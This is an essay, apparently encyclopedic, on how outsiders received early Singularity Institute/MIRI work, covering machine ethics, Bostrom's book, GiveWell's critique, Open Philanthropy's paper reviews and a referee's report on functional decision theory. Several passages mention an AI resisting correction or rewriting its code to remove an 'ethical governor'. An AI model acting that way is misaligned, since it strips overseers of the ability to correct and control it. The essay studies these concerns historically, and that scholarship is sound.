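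Some responses were dismissive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime", saying it distracted people from their dependence on the internet, a more serious threat that had already arrived. A LessWrong discussion started by Muehlhauser, *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (2012), quotes the passage. Wei Dai complained there that Dennett hardly explained his dismissal and spent the rest of his paper on Chalmers's theory of consciousness. Dennett's point about priorities could be right even if an intelligence explosion is possible, but it does not show which step of the argument fails.

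Academics working on self-improving AI could evidently feel neglected too. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. According to a reader's summary in the same discussion, his paper was partly a rebuke to other authors for ignoring the mathematical results on such machines.

An invited response is also easier to get into a journal than an ordinary paper. One commenter explained that editors often ask for such papers and make few corrections. The physicist Frank Tipler, one of the respondents, argued that the singularity was inevitable and certain to be good. The physics appalled readers, and one asked whether the institute would gain anything from appearing in philosophy journals alongside papers like this. Another replied that if such a paper could pass review, people probably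 thought even less of writers who had not tried to publish in journals, or had tried and failed.

### A textbook and a dissertation

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook in the field. In the third edition (2009), they spent about three pages on whether success in AI could mean the end of the human race, and cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

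Russell and Norvig summarised the chapter's advice that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while recognising that their design may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They then restated the task as one of "mechanism design", an established subject in economics and computer science concerned with making rules that lead to good results. They saw the challenge as setting up checks and balances under which AI systems could develop, and giving those systems utility functions that would stay friendly as they changed. The passage is short, in a book of more than a thousand pages, but it brought the problem to AI students in terms their lecturers would recognise.

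In the exchange in *Tumblr on MIRI*, Alexander mentioned that Russell's website linked to MIRI and that Russell planned to attend its next workshop. Su3su2u1 was not impressed and answered that if Russell wanted to help, he should publish a good technical result with Yudkowsky. Both had a point. The textbook shows that two leading researchers thought the argument worth teaching, but not that they had used it in their research.

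The Rutgers dissertation that reportedly named CFAI as an inspiration is a better example of someone building on the institute's work. The description on LessWrong fits a 2011 philosophy dissertation about how to act when you do not know which moral theory is true. It argues that some actions would count as good under a wide range of theories, even ones nobody has thought of yet. For example, money and liberty, which John Rawls called "primary goods", help people pursue almost any aim, so an agent who gains them is more likely to bring about good consequences, whatever turns out to be good. The argument requires only that some theory on which consequences matter could be true.

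The connection with CFAI is fairly clear. Yudkowsky had wanted an AI to treat its goals as a hypothesis and still act sensibly while learning more. The dissertation is about what a person should do in a similar position, and it uses the answer to defend some liberal policies. Its abstract does not mention AI. The LessWrong commenter reported that the introduction discussed CFAI at greater length than its other two inspirations, Rawls and Mill. If so, a moral philosopher had taken an idea from CFAI and applied it to a different subject. But this is one dissertation, and it came ten years after CFAI.

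### Had machine ethics caught up?

Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, was the academic field closest to the institute's work. In March 2011, after reading what he estimated was 80% of its literature, Muehlhauser wrote that the field had not quite caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001 on the most important issues. He thought this was partly because the institute had never explained its ideas in journals in the language specialists used.

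A fair test is to compare how each side answered the question of what happens when people give a machine a mistaken moral judgement.

By 2006, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had built MedEthEx, one of the field's best-known programs, which gives advice about patients who refuse treatment. A doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, and has to consider three duties: respecting the patient's choice, avoiding harm and doing good. The Andersons scored each option on how far it satisfied or violated each duty. They gave the program the right answers for four cases, and it derived a general rule from them. The doctor should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or lose a large benefit. The rule also gave what the Andersons considered the right answer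 in the other 14 possible cases.

If one of the four answers had been wrong, the program would have searched for a rule that fitted the mistake. It had no way to check whether its teachers were reliable. Someone would have had to notice the wrong answer, correct it and train the program again. This would have been easy, because the rule was short enough to read and the program had no way to resist.

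CFAI was about a machine that might resist correction. Yudkowsky wanted it to treat a mistaken judgement as fallible evidence, so that it would accept a correction or even find the mistake itself. Muehlhauser was right that CFAI had dealt with this problem in 2001 and that MedEthEx did not address it.

The Andersons had a working program and a rule that doctors could check, while nobody had built the system in CFAI. CFAI also gives a doctor little help in weighing a patient's freedom against the patient's health. Muehlhauser's claim was about "the most important issues", which depend on what one is building. Keeping machines' goals correctable matters most if they will soon rewrite themselves, but the quality of their advice matters more if they will be advising hospitals.

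The institute's researchers thought the approach taken in machine ethics would fail for very powerful machines. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues rejected the idea that an AI could be made friendly by adding a "conscience module". Some machine ethicists were working on similar designs. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. This design is sensible for a robot that cannot alter the governor, but an AI that can rewrite its own code might remove the governor if it interfered with the AI's goal.

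Other academics had written about self-improvement and the control of AI. The 2012 bibliography lists a journal article by the social scientist Perri 6 on ethics, regulation and accountability in AI, published in 2001, the same year as CFAI. It also lists J. Storrs Hall's chapter on "ethics for self-improving machines", in a 2011 collection that the Andersons edited for Cambridge University Press. Work on the institute's main concern had therefore begun to appear in the field by the time Muehlhauser wrote, although Hall, like Yudkowsky, came from outside it.

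Several authors rejected the institute's terms in their titles. In 2008 Thomas Blake, Bernd Carsten Stahl and N. B. Fairweather gave a paper called "Robot Ethics: Why 'Friendly AI' Won't Work" at ETHICOMP, a conference on computer ethics. Mark Waser presented "Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser than 'Friendly AI'" at the 2011 AGI conference, where Yudkowsky also presented a paper on complex values. Goertzel offered "coherent aggregated volition" as an alternative to CEV on his blog in 2010. Citation counts include works like these, which show that critics thought Yudkowsky's proposals important enough to oppose but are not evidence of agreement.

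### Influence that citations miss

Timeless decision theory was discussed mainly on LessWrong, according to Timelines. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, later wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he had always struggled with Yudkowsky's writings on the subject, though he thought many of his blog posts were "gems". Schwarz published his referee's report on a paper about the theory's successor partly to show why the newer theory had trouble gaining acceptance among academic philosophers, which he treated as a separate question from whether it was wrong. His report dates from 2018, so it is only indirect evidence about earlier readers.

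People who had not read Yudkowsky could also arrive at similar ideas. In May 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a decision procedure, apparently devised by Joshua Von Korff, that gave the answers Yudkowsky wanted in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky did not post the main ingredients of his own theory on LessWrong until more than two years later. So a philosopher who published something similar in 2012 without citing him would not necessarily have read LessWrong.

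Better examples of influence without citation come from people who worked in AI. Alexander pointed to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had written that a grant from the institute funded some of his early research and had once called the institute "the best hope that we have". When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Legg helped persuade Google to set up an AI ethics board. Alexander admitted that Legg and the others might have pressed for the same board even if they had never heard of the institute.

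### Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) used the institute's work more fully than any earlier academic book. The wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* mentions that his work on the intelligence explosion influenced the book, but Bostrom also took up Yudkowsky's proposals about goals.

In his discussion of how an AI could learn values in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom explained "external reference semantics" from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), along with its idea that an AI should do what its programmers were trying to tell it to do. His explanations of both were much easier to follow than Yudkowsky's.

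Bostrom discussed CEV, which Yudkowsky had published in 2004 but had not written for philosophers, at greater length. He quoted its central formula, set out Yudkowsky's reasons for it and compared it with other possible goals. One alternative was to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right. This would avoid deciding whose wishes to extrapolate, but it assumes that there are moral facts, and morality might demand sacrifices that people would hate. Bostrom also considered a weaker version, in which the AI follows humanity's extrapolated wishes as long as they are morally permissible.

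Bostrom's book is weak evidence of outside reception, because he had been Yudkowsky's editor and co-author. Su3su2u1 would have considered it part of the echo chamber, with some justification.

Most readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were outside academia. According to *Tumblr on MIRI*, the book was a *New York Times* bestseller, and *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* reviewed it favourably. Its popularity probably did more to spread Yudkowsky's ideas than to add to his citations. A researcher who learned about coherent extrapolated volition or the problem of correcting an AI's goals from Bostrom could cite Bostrom, whose book was easier to read and came from Oxford University Press.

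### How later writers see these texts

Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace concerns about alignment back to *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and describe most thought on the subject before 2000 as "extremely speculative". They note that even Alan Turing wrote that he had no very convincing arguments for his views on thinking machines. On this account, serious work began at about the time Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded the institute, which places their early documents at the start of that work. The timing does not show how much of the change was their doing.

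In his 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that he had read many old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to understand the history of the field. He concluded from them that Yudkowsky's record, and to some extent that of the people around him, was worse than he had realised. His examples included the early expectations that nanotechnology would soon threaten human survival and that a small team could build a superhuman AI within about a decade.

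Garfinkel acknowledged that how he found his examples affected how representative they were. Anyone who searches fifteen years of informal writing for failed predictions will find some, and most academics have left no such record of what they believed at 20. But not all the predictions were casual remarks, since the 2010 target date came from the institute's founding plan.

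## What outside assessors made of the work

Some of the closest readers of the institute's work were people deciding whether to fund it. GiveWell, the charity evaluator, questioned the institute's staff in 2011 and published a long critique in 2012. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, commissioned specialists to review MIRI's mathematics. These assessments came too late to shape most of the texts, but the assessors asked many of the questions an editor would have asked referees.

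### GiveWell's interview and critique

When Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff in February 2011, he already agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival and that a Friendly one would be enormously valuable. But he doubted that this team could bring one about. He knew too little about AI to judge the work himself, and the famous people who knew more mostly seemed to ignore it.

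He therefore asked for achievements that an outsider could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The mission did not strictly require any of these, but he reasoned that people with rare insight should be able to use it to produce something impressive, and that trying to do so would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions. Their existing publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance.

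The staff answered that their effort to publish in journals was a test of this kind. They blamed their thin record partly on changes of plan. Yudkowsky, for instance, had been creating a programming language, Flare, that might have impressed outsiders, but he dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem. Their fear of spreading dangerous knowledge also made them less willing to pursue patents and products.

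They also pointed to their donor Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas without finding one. Karnofsky thought that talking to Tallinn might change his mind, and GiveWell (2011) published their exchange. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This endorsement did not persuade Karnofsky.

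In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. By then he had read most of the Sequences and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, and had talked at length with the institute's supporters, some of whom dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he made three main objections and wrote that the institute had published no clear answer to any of them. He admitted that he had no tight case against its work, but thought nobody could have one because its arguments were "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible".

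One of Karnofsky's objections was that an AI designed to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute had a formal argument for its design and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where specialists with decades of practice still publish proofs of security that turn out to be wrong, or to prove the wrong thing. Many of those proofs had passed peer review, so refereeing would not have answered this objection.

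Karnofsky also thought the institute was preparing for too specific a future. He estimated a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute seemed to assume advanced AI would be an "agent" rather than a "tool". A tool, as he described it, works out which action would score highest on some measure and explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action itself. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. He thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, that a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent, and that it could help people solve the problem of Friendliness.

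Yudkowsky replied in June that a powerful planning program could do harm even if it only displayed its plans. He argued that making one safe would take the same expertise as making an agent safe, because someone would still have to work out from the mathematics of a design what it would do in the real world. Karnofsky had already made the objection to Tallinn in 2011, and the closest thing to an answer he could find in the institute's writing was a blog post about a different kind of machine. A referee could have asked for an answer before publication, but Yudkowsky's reply came only after Karnofsky had publicly refused to recommend donations to the institute.

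The rest of the critique was about the organisation. The institute's best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific views, and Karnofsky suspected that they didn't share them. He thought its staff were too selective about whose feedback they took seriously. When outsiders rejected an argument, staff often seemed to blame the outsiders' poor reasoning instead of sharpening the argument. He also noted how few publications the institute had per person and a theft of about $119,000, more than a fifth of a year's budget.

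Muehlhauser saw a draft and gave Karnofsky a comment to print at the top. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky counted this as a significant mark in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser's comment is also better evidence of how the institute had worked than the critique itself, because he had seen it from the inside. But he had been in charge for only six months, so he had less to lose than his predecessors by admitting the problems.

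In the comments, Muehlhauser listed changes since September 2011, including proper bookkeeping and a bibliography of AI risk. The institute had also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain timeless decision theory in a leading philosophy journal. But the first journal article on this family of theories in MIRI's list appeared in 2020, and other people wrote it. In a longer reply in July 2012, Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and said that writing up hundreds of them precisely would take a lot of resources.

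### Open Philanthropy's review of five results

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, and MIRI had mathematical results that specialists could check. Open Philanthropy reviewed five that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy from the previous 18 months:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, already in the proceedings of a 2015 conference
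- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished 2015 draft by Vadim Kosoy
- "Inductive Coherence" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (2016), by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor
- "logical induction", an unpublished result that MIRI presented in person

Each of the four papers was read by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. However, it lists only seven outside reviews of the four papers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, its AI risk officer, assessed logical induction, because MIRI wanted it kept confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. At the end, the staff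 and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

Several of these people already had ties to the institute or its critic. Christiano had written papers with MIRI's researchers, and Dewey had been a research associate. Amodei had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique, as had Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation. Few people knew the subject well enough to assess it, and most of those who did had already taken part in the argument. The outside reviewers were therefore a useful check, though they knew less about why MIRI wanted the results.

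Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers. The outside reviewers filled in a form much like a journal's, with questions about novelty, correctness, clarity and earlier work, plus one about how long someone else would need to get similar results.

The paper on HOL did best. It addresses the problem of self-trust behind the Löbian obstacle for a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Fallenstein and Kumar made the necessary reasoning possible in HOL for any fixed number of updates. The more updates the program has to allow for, the more "inaccessible cardinals" it has to assume. These are infinite sets so large that their existence cannot be proved from the usual axioms, though logicians often assume they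 exist.

The outside reviewer thought this was the first system of its kind and called the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project straight away. The main weakness was that the authors had not tried their method on a program that updates itself. HOL also still lacked the kind of working proof checker such a program would need. Kumar was already leading a follow-up project, but it was going slowly because HOL needed more development.

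"Inductive Coherence" is about logical uncertainty, such as what probability to give each possible value of a digit of π that nobody has calculated. It describes an algorithm that gives any mathematical statement a probability and revises it as the algorithm runs for longer. The paper proves that these probabilities eventually settle down and respect certain logical relationships along the way.

One reviewer, who was working on decisions under limited computing power, did not see why those relationships were the right ones to care about. The algorithm was also far too slow to use, because its running time is doubly exponential. If stage n takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, stage 5 takes about 4 billion and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. Anyone who stopped it early would probably have no way to tell how close its answer was to the final one. The reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were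 smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", then asked readers to take this with a huge grain of salt, having only glanced at two or three of MIRI's other papers.

"Asymptotic Convergence" deals with a learner that makes a series of predictions but finds out each result only after a delay, and these delays can grow without limit. They represent computations that take longer and longer to finish. The paper proves that its algorithm eventually predicts as well as the best possible forecaster, provided that forecaster is among those the algorithm can consult.

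A reviewer who knew the research on delayed feedback found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem and thought fixing them would take considerable effort. The paper also wrongly described earlier work as able to handle only bounded delays. The reviewer asked why the authors had not tried a standard method that averages the forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to those with better records.

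In response to this review, Taylor posted clarifications of the proof, which MIRI added to the online version of the paper. Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replies that the reviewer had also missed an example in the paper in which the standard method fails. In the example, outcomes come in longer and longer batches. A single coin toss decides every outcome in a batch, and the learner sees the results only when the batch is over. After a long batch of heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads has an excellent record, so the average strongly favours heads in the next batch, even though the right prediction is still 50%.

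The paper's other outside reviewer thought that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive its main results in "a day or two". The first had estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write out a correct proof. A single expert's estimate of how hard a result was to reach is evidently not very reliable. The reviewers also disagreed about the literature. One listed several earlier works on delays, at least two of which allowed delays to grow without limit, while the other did not know of any.

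Overall, the reviewers and advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper on HOL was a clear exception, and Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more in the same time, so the comparison partly reflected the supervision MIRI's researchers lacked by working outside a university.

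The advisers also doubted that the research would make AI safer. They rated the work about as promising as other AI safety proposals in one of their four published reviews. In the other three, they rated it "less promising than usual" or hesitated between that and "no special claim to relevance". They agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress. They expected such systems to rely on rules of thumb and training rather than on proofs about themselves.

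Several assessors doubted their own competence. One adviser called the HOL paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but added that they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality. The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result. Open Philanthropy could find only one suitable outside reviewer for the HOL paper, so the most favourable verdict in the exercise depends mainly on one person.

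### What the sample left out

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher was likely to contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped to write. These choices were sensible for a funder but make the review a poor guide to the institute's earlier work. Yudkowsky wrote none of the four papers, and only the HOL paper and Kosoy's draft date from 2015. The reviewers were not asked about "Tiling Agents", timeless decision theory or CEV.

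The papers' five results were also all about making systems reliable. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a post from later in 2016, lists this as one of three parts of alignment research. The other two are getting better approximations of human values and limiting the harm from systems that are unreliable or approximate those values poorly.

The success of the HOL paper, the only one of the four already in refereed proceedings, is weak evidence for the value of refereeing. Referees had also seen "Inductive Coherence", and Soares expected Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers to respond to it much as the referees for the conference IJCAI had. The HOL paper addressed specialists, which probably helped, and one of its writers was a major contributor to HOL. A strong paper is also more likely to get into a conference in the first place. Separating these explanations would require comparing many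 more papers.

### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the outside reviewers' verdicts. The table shows the probabilities Soares gave and the verdicts the papers received.

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both outside reviewers were critical |
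| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |

Soares predicted fairly well how outsiders would see the two papers by Garrabrant and his colleagues. But he was wrong about the HOL paper, which he expected most reviewers not to understand. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. The gaps in the proof of "Asymptotic Convergence" came close to being serious flaws, though Soares called the proof only "a bit lax".

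Soares had thought another paper, on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, was more likely to impress, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good review. Open Philanthropy did not review it. A different selection might have produced a better average, although Soares did not expect most reviewers to like that paper.

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for long discussions with its researchers. If this was true, bad reviews were weak evidence of a lack of progress. But Dewey had many conversations with MIRI's staff in his 100 hours, and he and the other decision-makers still had strong reservations, so a shortage of time could not explain all of the disagreement.

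Yudkowsky questioned whether difficulty was a good measure at all. In comments he wrote before the reviews, he argued that the ideas people could eventually use in a safe AI would have simple cores. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would look at one and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought a complicated proof was more likely to mean that MIRI was still confused. This is a reasonable objection to counting the months a graduate student would need, but it does not answer the advisers' other doubt about whether the ideas would be useful even if they were right.

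In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It defended the two 2016 papers as steps towards logical induction. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relationships between statements, and "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in π. The simplest methods for each did not work together. Logical induction did both, and MIRI thought it much more significant than either paper. The outside reviewers could not have known this, since they had not seen the result.

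Soares thought the deeper disagreement was about AI itself. He expected it to be very hard to make a highly capable system safe without understanding in principle how it reasons, and he thought basic research might change which kind of AI people built first. Open Philanthropy's advisers were less convinced of both claims. Referees in an established field seldom have to settle such questions, because they and the authors usually agree on what the field is for.

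### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. After the review it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received.

Open Philanthropy gave the money largely for reasons unrelated to the five results. It was unsure of its own judgement, particularly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It also wanted more people working on AI risk and a wider variety of approaches. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

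The advisers and decision-makers also generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having stated the alignment problem early. Open Philanthropy knew that the institute had published detailed writing on the problem as early as 2001, when very few others were paying it much attention. CFAI came out that year, so it helped to earn the institute a grant fifteen years later, even though it had never been peer reviewed and its author had since disowned it.

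Open Philanthropy also saw drawbacks in MIRI's public writing. It believed that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that this had made many mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It thought some were reluctant to work on the problem because they feared being associated with MIRI. It gave no figures or examples, so it is hard to say how many researchers reacted this way.

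In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to what it had decided against in 2016. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction by a reviewer who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

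Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It had concluded only that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That can justify a grant, because a funder can support many unlikely projects and gain a great deal from one that succeeds. The size of the grant does not show that the papers would have passed review, because a journal editor has to decide whether a particular paper is sound and worth reading.

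A great deal depended on a single reader. Journals that rely on two or three referees have the same problem, but an author can usually try another journal. Very few organisations were willing to spend months assessing MIRI's mathematics.

### A referee's report on functional decision theory

Journal referees' reports on the institute's work are hard to find because journals normally keep them confidential. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, however, discussed publicly his review of *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which presented the successor to timeless decision theory. In 2018 he published his main criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* and explained why he had not recommended accepting the paper.

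Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. Functional decision theory instead judges it by what would happen if the theory recommended that action to everyone who follows it, including you. Schwarz thought this led to "insane" advice in some cases. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because a blackmailer who can predict your refusal is unlikely to try.

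Some numbers make the disagreement clearer. Say that ruin would cost you $10,000, and that the blackmailer approaches only people expected to pay and misjudges one person in a million. Someone who always refuses loses, on average:

1/1,000,000 × $10,000 = $0.01

Someone who always pays blackmail loses about $1, so it is better to be a person who refuses. But if a blackmailer has already approached you by mistake, refusing costs $10,000 and paying costs $1. Schwarz thought only this second comparison was relevant to what you should do. He accepted that neither side could prove its view from premises the other shared.

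He did not count this against the paper, writing that he was rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers either. He thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, explain it clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments. In his view, this one met only the first standard.

His most serious complaint was about a gap in the theory. The theory is a mathematical function, so what it recommends in a given case is a mathematical fact. If it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, then "the theory recommends taking both" is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5". Mathematicians sometimes suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime number, to derive a contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty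 and would also contain a million dollars.

Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged that they could not yet say how such suppositions should work. LessWrong's writers had left essentially the same gap in updateless decision theory almost ten years earlier. They had treated it as an open problem, while Schwarz thought it left unclear what the theory recommends.

A literature search could have prevented other complaints. The paper did not mention two earlier proposals that closely resembled the theory, one by Justin Fisher and one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. It criticised rival theories without discussing most of their detailed versions, and some of the criticism was mistaken. It also said repeatedly that people who follow its theory do better than others, which depends on how one measures success. Schwarz suggested dropping all claims about what would happen if the person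 took the action, which would remove one of the confusions.

Schwarz recommended that the journal allow resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of revision. He thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds. He attributed the rejection mainly to a lack of clarity and accuracy, and denied that it was due to the authors' position outside academia. He pointed out that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so a rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad.

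Schwarz's report is only one assessment, and he takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he disagrees with the theory from the start. But his criticisms of the missing references and the gap in the mathematics do not depend on that view. The related paper that Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein was published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. This fits Schwarz's explanation that presentation was the main obstacle, and suggests that a co-author trained in philosophy could help with that.

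In the comments below Schwarz's post, one reader argued that several of his examples were impossible, because someone who follows the theory would never face a blackmailer able to predict them perfectly. Schwarz replied that he had meant very reliable predictors, not perfect ones. In 2020 another reader passed on an argument from LessWrong that a person facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of themselves in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and had seen no argument that the point should affect a rational choice.

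Other academics have said little in public. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill observed that many rationalists took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had almost never explained why. A later post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. Its author hopes to find a way out, starting from the idea that the two groups may have different aims.
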